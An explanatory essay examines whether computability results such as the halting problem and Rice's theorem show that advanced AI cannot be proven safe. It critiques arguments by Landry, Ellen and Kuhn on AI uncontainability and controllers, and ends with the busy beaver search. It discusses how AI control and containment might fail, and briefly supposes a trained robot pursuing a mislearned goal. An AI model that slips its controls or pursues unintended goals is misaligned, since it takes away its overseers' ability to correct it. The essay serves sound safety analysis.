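# Can Conclusions About Simple Programs Be Applied to Advanced AI?

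## What makes a program simple or complex?

A computer program is a finite text of instructions that a machine carries out. Since the 1930s, logicians and computer scientists have asked what one can establish about a program's behaviour from its text, without running it. Formal verification, which engineers use on real software, is the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement. Computability theory studies which questions a mechanical procedure can settle. Some of its best-known theorems show that certain questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives a correct yes or no answer in finite time for every case.

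People who assess the risks of advanced AI draw both on proofs that particular programs are correct and on proofs that program behaviour is undecidable in general, and they sometimes reach opposite conclusions. In its simplest form, one argument is that engineers can prove an AI safe because an AI is a program and they can prove programs correct. The opposing argument is that nobody can prove an AI safe because an AI is a program and program behaviour is undecidable. Published versions are more careful. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, cites the verification of an operating system in arguing that designers can make AI systems behave predictably. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no procedure can determine whether an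 arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs, given its inputs, satisfy some chosen test. It adds that developers could still build AIs from operations already proved aligned. The two views are consistent, because the lack of a procedure that works for every model doesn't rule out proofs about models built in a particular way.

Each inference goes from programs that people understand well to programs they understand much less. Whether it is sound depends heavily on what "simple" and "complex" mean, and these words can refer to at least four different things.

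### Four senses of "simple"

A program may be simple because its text is short, or because its behaviour is predictable, meaning that someone can work out what it will do with much less effort than running it would take. It may also be simple because it belongs to a restricted class, such as programs written in a language without loops that can repeat without limit, or programs with a fixed, finite memory. Some facts about such a program follow from its class alone. Finally, a program may be simple because it is isolated from the world. It receives its input at the start, and nothing that happens outside while it runs affects its output.

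For very small programs the four usually go together, which is probably why we use one word for all of them. A program that returns 0 and stops is simple in every sense. Other programs can be simple in one sense and complex in another. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of black or white cells that a fixed rule recolours at every step according to the colours of neighbouring cells. Two others are an operating-system kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's memory and devices, and a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

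| Program | Length | Behaviour | Class | Contact with the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 | One line | Predictable | No loops | None |
| Cellular automaton with an irregular pattern | A few lines | Hard to predict without running it | Each step is loop-free; memory has no limit if the row can grow | None |
| Operating-system kernel | Thousands of lines or more | Predictable in the respects that a proof covers | Finite memory, but meant to run indefinitely | Constant, through devices and other programs |
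| Large language model | Short code, plus billions of learned numbers | Hard to predict | One forward pass has a fixed number of steps | None in one forward pass; wide once it has tools and users |

The automaton is about as short as a useful program can be, yet some of its rules produce irregular patterns. The kernel is long and constantly interacts with its surroundings, yet engineers have proved properties of a kernel that they designed to be verified. The language model is harder to classify. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, without feeding the output back in, and the number of operations it performs is fixed by the size of the input. It is therefore as simple as the program that returns 0 when judged by loops, but it is much longer and much harder to predict. A claim that a result "holds for simple programs" is thus unclear until the writer specifies which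 kind of simplicity is meant.

### Specifications and semantic properties

Computability theory needs a definition of "program" that does not depend on any particular computer. The usual choice is the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. As the textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* explains, this choice does not affect the results, because one can translate programs mechanically between Turing machines and languages such as C or Python. A program's input is the string of symbols it receives. A program's text is also a string of symbols, so one program can be the input to another, as when a compiler translates a program. The proofs below depend on this.

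A specification is an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, against which someone can attempt a proof. "Sorts the list" is nearly exact enough, and "for every finite list of whole numbers, outputs the same numbers in ascending order" is a full specification. The *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* gives the example of an app store gatekeeper who must decide from an application's code whether it is safe enough to admit. To turn "safe enough" into a specification, the gatekeeper has to write down which acts it excludes. A minimal requirement would be that the application does not go into an infinite loop, but no method can check even this for every application.

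A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written. For example, "outputs 0 on every input" is semantic, but "contains the word *while*" is a property of the text, which a search function can check immediately. A property is semantic if any two programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs must either both have it or both lack it, even when their code differs. "Stops within five steps" is not semantic in this strict sense, because a slow program and a fast one can compute the same thing, and anyone can decide it by running the program for five steps.

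### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Running the program can confirm that it stops, but a program that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop later. A solution would therefore need some way to work out the answer from the program's text.

No general solution exists. The argument that usually goes under Turing's name is short, and Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give it in a form close to this:

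1. Suppose that there is a program H which takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and always outputs correctly whether *p* halts on *x*.
2. Use H as a component in a new program, *q*. Given the text of a program *p*, *q* first calls H to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text.
3. If the output of H is "halts", *q* enters an endless loop. If the output is "does not halt", *q* stops immediately.
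4. Now run *q* on the text of *q*. If H outputs "halts", *q* loops forever. If H outputs "does not halt", *q* stops. In both cases H is wrong about *q*.
5. H was supposed to be right about every program, so there is no such H.

The proof is in effect a recipe that takes any proposed halting tester, however it works, and produces a case the tester gets wrong. *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* writes the recipe out in Python and tries it on a deliberately crude tester, which classifies a program as non-halting whenever its text contains a loop. The recipe produces a program that contains a loop, so the tester outputs "does not halt". When the program receives that output, it skips the loop and halts. A better tester would classify this program correctly, but the recipe would then produce a different program that the better tester gets wrong.

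The history of the halting problem is less straightforward than textbooks suggest. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, studied machines that print the digits of a number without end, and Hamkins and Nenu note that his paper never uses the word "halt". He proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will print infinitely many digits. He used this to show that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, say 0. This "printing problem" is nearly the same as the halting problem, since one can treat the printing of a special symbol as the signal to stop, or have a machine print such a symbol when it stops. Hamkins and Nenu trace the self-referential argument to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis, dividing the credit much as Lucas (2021) does in *The origins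 of the halting problem*. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result.

Turing certainly knew a direct proof later. Strachey (1965) recalled in a letter to *The Computer Journal* that Turing had told him one in a railway carriage in 1953, and that he had promptly forgotten the details. The letter gives Strachey's reconstruction, which uses a three-line routine. The theorem has since been checked more strictly than most. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a theorem-proving program to a proof, supplying some definitions and intermediate lemmas themselves.

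### Rice's theorem

The difficulty of deciding whether a program halts extends to other questions about program behavior, such as whether a program that controls machinery ever sends a command it must not send. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) showed that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs, a result known as Rice's theorem. The condition "some have and others lack" excludes only trivial cases, such as a property that every program has, for which the answer is always yes.

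Some programs have the property "never sends the forbidden command, on any input", and others do not. If a checker C could read the text of any program and always determine correctly whether it has this property, C could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program *p* and input *x*, we can write a new program *w* that ignores its own input, runs *p* on *x* while discarding anything *p* tries to send, and then sends the forbidden command.

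If *p* halts on *x*, *w* reaches its second instruction and sends the command. If *p* runs forever, *w* never reaches that instruction, and it sends nothing because it discards everything *p* produces. So *w* has the property exactly when *p* does not halt on *x*. If C existed, a program could determine whether *p* halts on *x* by mechanically writing *w* and giving its text to C, without running *w*. But no program can do that for every *p* and *x*, so C does not exist. CSER gives essentially this construction as a two-instruction program whose second instruction calls `unsafe_function()`.

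The same argument works for any semantic property other than running the forbidden command. Consider a program that runs forever and outputs nothing, and suppose that it lacks the property (if it has the property, argue about the opposite property instead). Some other program *b* has the property. Let *w* run *p* on *x* silently and then behave exactly like *b*. Then *w* has the property if *p* halts and lacks it if *p* does not, so a checker for the property would again decide halting. Rice's own proof was less direct, but most courses now teach this one.

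Rice also showed that a procedure can list all the programs whose output includes a given value, such as the forbidden command in the example. The procedure runs a program on all possible inputs in rotation, a few steps at a time, adding new inputs along the way. If the program sends the forbidden command on any input, this search will, in principle, eventually find it. If the program never sends the command, the search continues forever, and Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure that would always confirm the command's absence.

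### What the theorems quantify over

Both theorems have the same logical form. No single procedure can output a correct yes or no for every program after a finite time, even with no limit on how long that time may be. Relaxing any one of these requirements can make such a procedure possible.

The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program halts. It does not follow that the halting of some particular program is undecidable. For one program and one input the answer is either yes or no, so either a procedure that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is correct, though we may not know which. The *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* gives a Python program of about ten lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two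 primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have not settled that conjecture since 1742. Settling it would tell us whether this program halts, but the halting problem would still be undecidable.

Turing distinguished between a single method that works for every machine and methods that work only for some. He considered a sequence of digits that records, for each machine in a numbered list, whether it prints infinitely many digits. He remarked that, as far as anyone knew, people might be able to calculate any given number of digits of the sequence, but not by a uniform process, and that at some point further digits would require an essentially new method. Rice made the same reservation directly after stating his theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

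The theorems also allow for a procedure that sometimes gives no answer. A checker that reports that programs without loops halt, and outputs "don't know" for all others, always finishes and is never wrong. Its use is limited, though, because it gives no answer for many programs that do halt. Practical checkers aim to answer for more programs, but they can never answer for all of them.

In these theorems, "every program" means every text that a programmer could write, including contrivances such as *q* and *w* that nobody would write except to prove a theorem. Restricting the class of programs may help, depending on the class and the question. For example, the halting problem is trivial for programs in which the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts, because they always halt. Rice's theorem still has force for these programs, as Rice showed using the primitive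 recursive functions, a class of functions that they compute. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs some other program *p* for exactly *n* steps, and sends the forbidden command if *p* has halted by then. This program always finishes, but deciding whether it sends the command for *some* value of *n* is the same as deciding whether *p* ever halts, because *n* can be arbitrarily large.

Finite memory is a stronger restriction. Suppose an isolated program has *n* bits of memory, including those that record its current place in the program text. It can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs for 2ⁿ steps without stopping, it must have been in some state twice, and since each state determines the next, it will repeat the same states forever. Halting is therefore decidable, because we can run the program for 2ⁿ steps and check whether it has stopped. Given a fixed list of possible inputs,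 we can use the same method to determine whether it ever sends the forbidden command.

A decidable question may still be infeasible to answer. A program with 300 bits of memory has up to 2³⁰⁰ possible memory states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which exceeds common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster computers do not weaken the theorems of Turing and Rice, which already allow unlimited time. For programs with finite memory, the theorems leave open whether a proof exists that is short enough for anyone to find.

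## Why do some argue that what holds for simple programs fails for advanced AI?

The theorems of Turing and Rice do not rule out proofs about what a program with finite memory and no contact with the world will do. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has restated Landry's arguments for AI safety researchers, think such proofs become impossible once an AI is advanced enough.

People who argue this have a particular kind of AI in mind. Landry calls an AI "general" if it can respond in many domains, as a person can. A narrow AI might only answer medical questions or work on one factory floor. Ellen prefers the term "fully autonomous AI". He means a body of code, stored in hardware, that keeps turning inputs and existing code into new code and can maintain itself without people. He treats the harms of today's fixed neural networks as a separate matter.

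### The argument in steps

Across their essays and interviews, the part of the argument that concerns simple and complex programs comes to this:

1. Anyone can read off what a short, fixed program such as an if-else statement will output, because the structure of the code shows it.
2. When a program's outputs return to it as inputs, its state keeps changing. Unless somebody finds a shorter computation with the same result, they have to run the program to learn what it does.
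3. An AI that acts in the world receives its inputs through noisy sensors, from surroundings that its own earlier outputs have altered. Even a perfect account of its code therefore leaves its effects open.
4. The AI also learns. It changes its own code in response to what has happened, so the code that someone examined is not the code that runs later.
5. Developers cannot escape this by building in firm limits on how the outputs may vary, because an AI with such limits could not adapt well enough to become autonomous.
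6. Therefore, a demonstration of safety that works for fixed, closed programs does not extend to such an AI.

The meaning of "simple" changes during the argument. The if-else statement is short and predictable, and it belongs to the restricted class of programs without loops. In the third premise, "simple" means isolated from the world. In the fourth, it means that the program's code doesn't change, which is a sense missing from the earlier list, because such a program can still be long, unpredictable and connected to the internet.

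Landry concludes that nobody could establish the safety of such an AI by any method. This is a stronger claim than that a proof no longer holds when its assumptions fail, which is hard to dispute. He and Ellen also argue that, over time, selection among the AI's parts would favour versions whose effects kill people. The six steps do not depend on that prediction, which needs a separate argument about evolution.

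### The message from space

Landry uses a thought experiment to explain why it is difficult to check an AI in advance. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, a March 2023 interview, he supposes that a radio telescope picks up a message from an alien civilisation. The message might be harmless, or it might work like a virus or prepare the way for the aliens to colonise Earth. A security analyst would like to know which before anyone reads it. Landry treats the message as one program and the analyst's method as another, so Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible message. He notes that virus scanners face the same problem with every document that arrives.

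The example fits Rice's theorem well because the analyst has no influence over what the aliens send. The usual reply to Landry is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and developers do influence what they build. One counterargument, from a Future of Life Institute interview that uses the same example, is that most AGI projects do no safety work, so the code they produce is in many ways arbitrary.

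Landry goes further in a second conversation, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*. He says that, in the general case, Rice's theorem prevents anyone from asserting that a system will be even 10 per cent aligned for even ten minutes. Running the system to find out doesn't help, because whoever runs it has already taken the risk, just as someone who reads the message has.

The claim about ten minutes is wrong for a closed program on a given input, because running the program for ten minutes settles the question. The tester can run a copy that isn't connected to anything it could damage. Landry's point about risk still holds in some cases. The output may cause harm through the person who reads it, as a very persuasive message might, or the tester may be unable to reproduce the inputs that the real system will receive. These difficulties come from contact with the world, not from Rice's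 theorem.

### What a controller would need

In both interviews Landry lists what people would have to be able to do in order to keep an AI safe:

- know the inputs to the system;
- model what happens inside it;
- predict its outputs;
- compare those outputs with a standard of safety;
- constrain its behaviour, by blocking either the inputs or the outputs.

He argues that all five are necessary and that none can be achieved to the level that safety requires. He illustrates that level with aircraft, which must meet a regulator's threshold for as long as they are in use. He says the obstacles are partly mathematical and partly physical, and include quantum uncertainty.

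The list describes only one kind of controller, which forecasts what a system will do and steps in if the forecast is bad. A fuse protects the wiring of a house by cutting the current when it rises above a set value, although nobody has modelled the appliances or predicted when people will switch them on. It meets the last condition and a crude version of the fourth, but not the first three. Landry is therefore wrong to present the five conditions as necessary in general. But a fuse guards against one easily measured danger, and all five may be necessary when the danger is hard to recognise at the point where it could be stopped.

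Rutt objected that absolute certainty is the wrong standard. No engineer can guarantee that a bridge will survive every earthquake or every resonance from passing cars, he said, but engineers can reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to open. Landry replied that bridge engineers have equations to predict how a structure will respond, and that their estimates improve with effort. For AI, he said, there is no approximation to improve, and we have no information about the system's internal state at an arbitrary future time.

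This claim goes well beyond Rice's theorem, which does not make every estimate about every program worthless. Earlier in the same conversation, Landry himself had accepted that people can approximately understand an AI's inputs and what it might do.

Landry gives a better answer to Rutt's next suggestion, which was to send a language model a million test prompts and study the statistics of its outputs. Landry broadly agreed, but he pointed out that the statistics describe the inputs that the testers chose. Once a system's outputs influence its later inputs, those inputs may become unlike anything in the test. For example, people publish what a chatbot writes, and the text becomes training material for the next version. Landry worries that over many such cycles a system could settle into a pattern that no test had revealed. This is a serious limit on testing but not yet on proof, because a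 proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

### Hashiness

Ellen uses the word "hashiness" for the degree to which someone must run a program to know its output. The word comes from hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a fixed-length string that changes beyond recognition if one letter of the input changes. Nobody knows a way to find the output of a good hash function on a new input without computing it. A program that returns its input unchanged is at the other extreme. Ellen places most programs somewhere in between, where people can work out some regular features of their behaviour in advance but must run the programs to see the rest.

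Feedback does not make a program hashy by itself. If a program doubles a number and feeds the result back to itself a thousand times, the final output is the first number multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and no one needs to run the program to know that. Ellen's proviso about shorter computations covers such cases. A thermostat also depends on feedback, which makes the room's temperature easier to predict.

Ellen grants that hashy programs can have regular features, so the important question is whether safety could be one of them. Ellen and Landry hoped to answer it mathematically with the researcher Anders Sandberg. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, lists the conversations that led to the model, including one on the control theory of AGI and a later one on the relations between a control system, an AGI and the human environment. According to the call,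 nobody had yet written a theorem in mathematical notation that derived uncontainability from sound premises about the world.

Sandberg proposed studying a toy version in which an AI and the system meant to keep it aligned are both functions on strings of bits. Each function would have two measures: its circuit complexity, which is the number of elementary operations needed to compute it, and its hashiness, here meaning how much it mixes information. A function can mix a lot of information and still be simple to compute. For example, a function that outputs 1 if an eight-bit string has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise, depends on every bit, since flipping any of them changes the answer, yet it takes only seven elementary operations to compute. This may be why the proposal has two measures instead of one.

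Ellen wants the model to show how an AI's possible output sequences divide into those that would kill people and those that would not. Suppose that every lethal sequence began with a 1 and every harmless one with a 0. A controller could then block the lethal ones by reading a single bit, however scrambled the AI's workings were. If the lethal sequences were instead scattered among the harmless ones as though a hash function had placed them, a controller would need about as much computation as that function to tell them apart. The prospects for control therefore depend much less on how scrambled the AI's workings are than on how finely safe and unsafe sequences are mixed.

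Ellen expects the mixture to be very fine. He argues that as an AI gains intelligence, it needs more components, and the ways they can interact with one another and with their surroundings grow faster than any controller's capacity to track them. The number of possible interactions does grow quickly, since ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred parts form 4,950. But we can't tell from this count which interactions are harmful, or whether the harmful ones share some feature that a controller could detect.

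The plan in the call was to have at least one draft paper by the following April. Ellen later wrote that Sandberg and two mathematicians were working on the model. As of October 2026, the project does not seem to have published a paper or a theorem. Until it does, hashiness is a suggestive idea with no agreed way to measure it in an actual AI.

### Proving one property of an unpredictable program

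Meanwhile, a small example can test whether unpredictability rules out a proof of safety. Take the following program:

```
x = input
repeat 1,000,000 times:  x = hash(x)
r = (x mod 21) - 5
output min(10, max(0, r))
```

The program hashes its input a million times and treats the result as a large whole number. It then takes the remainder on division by 21 and subtracts 5 to get *r*, a whole number from −5 to 15. The last line clips *r* to the range from 0 to 10. With a good hash function, nobody can predict the program's output for a new input without doing the million rounds or something equally laborious. Without that work, the best anyone can do is give odds of about 6 in 21 for an output of 0, the same for 10, and 1 in 21 for each whole number in between.

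Now suppose the specification is "every output lies between 0 and 10". The proof has three cases. If *r* is below 0, the output is 0. If *r* is above 10, the output is 10. Otherwise the output is *r*, which is already in the range.

The proof does not use the hash function, so one could replace everything before the last line with a neural network of any size, as long as it passed on a whole number. One could even use an interpreter that runs whatever program it receives. There would then be no general way to tell whether the last line would ever receive a number, but any output would still be in range. The specification would also hold with feedback or noise, because the three cases would be the same if each output became the next input or if a weather station supplied the inputs.

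So a program can satisfy the second and third premises of Landry and Ellen's argument and still have a property that anyone can prove in three lines. Someone who can't predict everything a program will do can still know that one property holds for all of its behaviour. Whether anyone can know this about the property that matters depends on the program's design and the specification.

The proof assumes that the machine executes the code as written, that every output passes through the last line, and that nothing earlier in the program can change that line. The fourth premise, about learning, casts doubt on the last assumption. If the first three lines could rewrite the fourth, the proof would no longer apply to the resulting program. One would need either a further argument that the rewriting preserves the clip or a barrier that the rewriting cannot change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The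 Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, separates verifying a fixed system from determining whether certified safety persists once the system can modify itself.

Whether limiting the number makes the program safe also depends on what the number does. If it sets the opening of a boiler valve, keeping it between 0 and 10 is safe only if every opening in that range is safe whenever the program might output it. An engineer who knows the boiler may be able to establish that. For an AI that writes to people, runs other programs and orders materials, nobody has a list of outputs that are harmless in all circumstances. The same sentence may help one reader and harm another. Landry and Ellen have a good point here, but it is about the difficulty of specifying what is safe, and it would hold even if we could predict the AI's every output.

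### Objections and replies

Readers of Ellen's essays have most strongly questioned the fifth premise, that firm limits would leave an AI unable to become autonomous. One critic found it sensible as an intuition but asked where the limit lies, since a trade-off can exist without starting to hurt at a level of ability that anyone cares about. For example, the clipped program can no longer output 11, which is a real loss of function but doesn't matter for some tasks. Ellen welcomed the questions as a way to clarify the scope of the argument and referred the critic to replies by Landry. In the essay, he calls the point arguable and gives no threshold. Without one, the premise supports the claim that safety reduces ability, but not the claim that the reduction is always too large.

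The same critic asked why an AI could not keep its goals in a fixed core, protected by redundant copies, while everything around it adapted. The core would learn new facts without altering the goals. Ellen agrees that comparison with a reference copy easily corrects a flipped bit. He worries about higher levels, where a combination of learned parts produces a bad effect and no reference copy defines the correct one. He adds that even a single AI would consist of many hardware parts that wear out and need replacing, so variants would arise and some would spread. His first reply is again about the lack of a specification. The second depends on whether the AI's own checks could suppress harmful variants, an empirical question that no theorem about programs has settled.

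Another critic pointed to semiconductor factories, where people and automatic systems catch and correct plenty of failures before they accumulate. Ellen answered that factories depend on a human economy, and that this dependence keeps them from doing too much harm to people. An AI that maintained itself would no longer depend on people, so only its control mechanisms would remain to prevent such harm. If he is right, the record of existing automated systems is weaker evidence for the safety of such an AI than it looks, though it does not follow that the control mechanisms would fail.

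Some objections concern presentation. One critic complained that Landry's writings use words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in non-standard senses, and that following them seems to require reading his 517-page book on metaphysics. The critic thought that anyone who claims to have demonstrated something should set it out in a clear and standard form. Ellen replied that he and his colleagues had moved away from "proof" and now wrote "formal reasoning". He also observed that not all proofs use mathematical notation, citing formal verification. But that example supports the critic's complaint, because formal verification uses a specification and rules of inference exact enough for a computer to check each step, and Landry's argument does not yet exist in a form that anyone could check that way.

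Another reader accepted much of the concern but denied that it shows safety is impossible in principle. This reader thought the considerations make it unwise to build such an AI and may show that controlling it is unworkable in practice. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be so, but it would be a different conclusion and would need different evidence. Supporting it would require comparing rates of error with rates of correction, and Ellen has said that calculating how fast the process would run is beyond him and needs a separate essay.

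### Does intelligence itself defeat prediction?

In a related argument, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Pessimism about AI Safety* that intelligence itself makes a system hard to predict, even without self-modification or noise. They suggest that if a less intelligent system can easily predict what another system will do, the other system is perhaps not so intelligent.

They first argue that nobody can make an AI safe without predicting whether its outcomes will fall within some target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. This does not require predicting every action, such as the next move of the Go program AlphaGo, which a person watching it cannot foresee.

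Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether giving an AI the right goals would let us avoid predicting its behaviour depends on what a goal is. If "the AI wants X" only summarises what the AI tends to do, we must already be able to predict its behaviour to know its goals. If the AI acquires its goals in training, we may be mistaken about which ones it acquired. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth and, once released with access to red paint, starts painting the ground red. Writing the goals in directly would solve the problem, but they regard this as a technological fantasy for the kinds of system people now train.

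Their main argument, which they call the self-prediction argument, has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty. It has to weigh the reasons in order to find out where they lead.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could run the algorithm on itself. It would then know with certainty the results of any deliberation that bears on whether it acts outside the target set.

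They conclude that no such algorithm can exist. They support the second premise by arguing that a safety algorithm would have to be simpler than the system it checks, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself. They acknowledge that the first premise rests on intuition. They also accept that an outsider might in principle predict from someone's brain whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. But this would take far more computation than making the choice, so it would not help the person predict the choice in advance.

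The argument moves from being unable to foresee the result of a deliberation to being unable to foresee one property of that result. Suppose that an intelligent system deliberates and its decision then passes through the clip from the example above. The system may not know which number it will choose, but it can be certain beforehand that the output will not exceed 10. Even if it resolved to defy this prediction, the output would stay in range. The first premise is plausible if it means that a system cannot foresee its whole decision, but the argument works only if it means that a system cannot foresee whether its behaviour will stay within the target set. This second claim is false when something outside the deliberation guarantees the property. It is more plausible when safety depends entirely on what the system decides, which is the case Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum seem to have in mind.

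They also acknowledge that their argument does not cover predictions that fall short of certainty, since people can often predict their own choices with high probability, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. In their view, the argument applies only to provable safety. They doubt that probabilistic predictions will be good enough, because the stakes are high and nobody has a method with provable error margins for such systems. They also cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem from 1970, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be as complex as the AI and might be just as dangerous. But the clip controls the output of a million rounds of hashing with two comparisons and no copy of the hash function. A controller may need to match a system's complexity to steer it precisely,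 but not to keep one quantity within bounds.

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter restatement, drops the self-prediction argument as inessential and relies on computability theory. It says that developers who want to guarantee an AI's safety must at least show that the AI will not run arbitrary programs, because otherwise its behaviour will be unpredictable. The version of the clipped program that contains an interpreter is a counterexample. It runs any program it receives, and much of what it does cannot be predicted by any general method, but the bound on its output is still provable. A developer could therefore give the guarantee by showing instead that, whatever the AI runs, its effects will stay within a limit that it cannot change.

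Readers of the restatement raised a different objection. One said that most people working on alignment had long ago given up on guarantees, and that proving a superintelligent AI safe was always hopeless. Kuhn answered that people should become more pessimistic about alignment than they already were once they see that it requires prediction, though he was not claiming that AGI would certainly be destructive. He added that not knowing an AGI's goals is enough to make it dangerous, and that the rational response is caution. One can accept this advice without accepting that prediction is impossible, provided that nobody has yet made the relevant predictions and that the people who want to deploy the system are responsible for making them.

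## Are short programs easy to predict?

The if-else statement in Landry and Ellen's argument is predictable mainly because it has no loops, not because it is short. Some very short programs with loops behave in ways that nobody has managed to work out.

### The busy beaver function

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a way to study how much very short programs can do. He considered Turing machines that read and write only 0s and 1s, and measured their length by the number of states, or rows in the machine's table of rules. For each symbol the machine might read, the row specifies what to write, which way to move along the tape, and which row to use next. Every machine starts on a tape of 0s. The busy beaver function S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that an *n*-state machine can take and still halt.

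No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could tell whether any *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape by running the machine for S(*n*) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. But the halting problem is undecidable even for machines that start on a blank tape, because a programmer can build any input into the machine itself.

Mathematicians can still look for individual values of S, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the search for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of its value in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) has this value.

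### Settling the five-state case

A five-state machine has ten entries in its table. Each entry is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or one of 20 possible instructions. There are therefore 21¹⁰ machines, or about 16.7 trillion, and each is short enough to specify with 44 bits.

Many of these tables differ only in entries that the machine never reaches or in the names of the states. Blanchard and colleagues avoided such duplicates by starting with an empty table, running the machine until it reached a missing entry, and creating a new machine for each way of filling in that entry. This left 181,385,789 machines, and the team had to establish whether each one halts.

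The halting machines were easy, because a modern computer runs 47 million steps quickly. For the rest, the collaborators wrote "deciders", programs that try to determine whether a machine halts and may give up without an answer. Nearly all the deciders look for a set of configurations, each made up of the tape's contents, the machine's position on the tape and its current state. The set must include the starting configuration and no halting ones, and a step from any configuration in the set must lead to one that is also in the set.

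For example, suppose a machine's first rule is "on reading 0, write 1, move right and stay in this state". The machine starts in the set of configurations where it is in that state, with only 0s under its head and to the right. The rule keeps it in this set, so it runs forever. Proving this doesn't require simulating the machine step by step, just as proving that the clipped program stays in range didn't require tracing the hash function.

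None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, and each of these needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Reaching that pattern at a trillion steps a second would take more than 10³² years, but the collaborators proved that it occurs.

The contributors checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Hundreds of people, most without an academic post, had contributed online since 2022. In 2024 one of them, known as mxdys, released a proof that lists every machine inside Coq, so that none can be missed by accident. Coq can check it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A sceptic who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions.

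The undecidability of the halting problem did not prevent any of this, but it meant that no single decider could work for machines of every size. The contributors therefore had to keep inventing methods until they had settled every five-state machine. They had no guarantee of success, and Blanchard and colleagues call it lucky that no five-state machine turned out to contain a hard open problem.

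The record-holding machine shows how little a table of rules may reveal. *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, by the journalist Ben Brubaker, describes it using a procedure that Pascal Michel proved equivalent in 1993. The procedure starts with *x* = 0 and divides *x* by 3 at each step. If the remainder is 0, *x* becomes (5*x* + 18)/3, and if it is 1, *x* becomes (5*x* + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine halts. The sequence begins 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, and the first value to leave a remainder of 2 is the fifteenth, 12,284. A third of all whole numbers leave that remainder, so one would expect the machine to halt after about three tries. It holds the record because it is an extreme case among many millions of machines.

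### Six states and Antihydra

With one more state, a machine can run for so many steps that the number is physically impossible to write out in standard notation, as Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) observed. A tower of three tens, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, is already a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In June 2025, mxdys found a six-state machine that halts only after more steps than a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, whose own height is a third tower about eight tens high.

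Blanchard and colleagues count about 33 billion six-state machines after removing duplicates. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 were still undecided on 30 October 2026, if machines count as one when the answer for one settles the other. The wiki's list of undecided machines gives 1,214 at the end of February and 999 at the end of August. AI systems have helped with many of the recent cases. Contributors can post these lists without independent verification, though a partial machine-checked proof exists for six states. The seven-state list still has more than 12 million machines.

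The best-known undecided machine is Antihydra, which mxdys picked out in June 2024. After a few steps of preparation, it does the following:

1. Start with *x* = 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If *x* is even, add 2 to the counter. If *x* is odd, subtract 1.
3. If the counter is at −1, halt.
4. Otherwise replace *x* with 3*x*/2, rounded down, and go back to instruction 2.

The values of *x* begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, odd values outnumber even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even values seem to turn up about equally often, so the counter tends to rise. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports that people have simulated 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) rounds, after which the counter was above 2³⁷.

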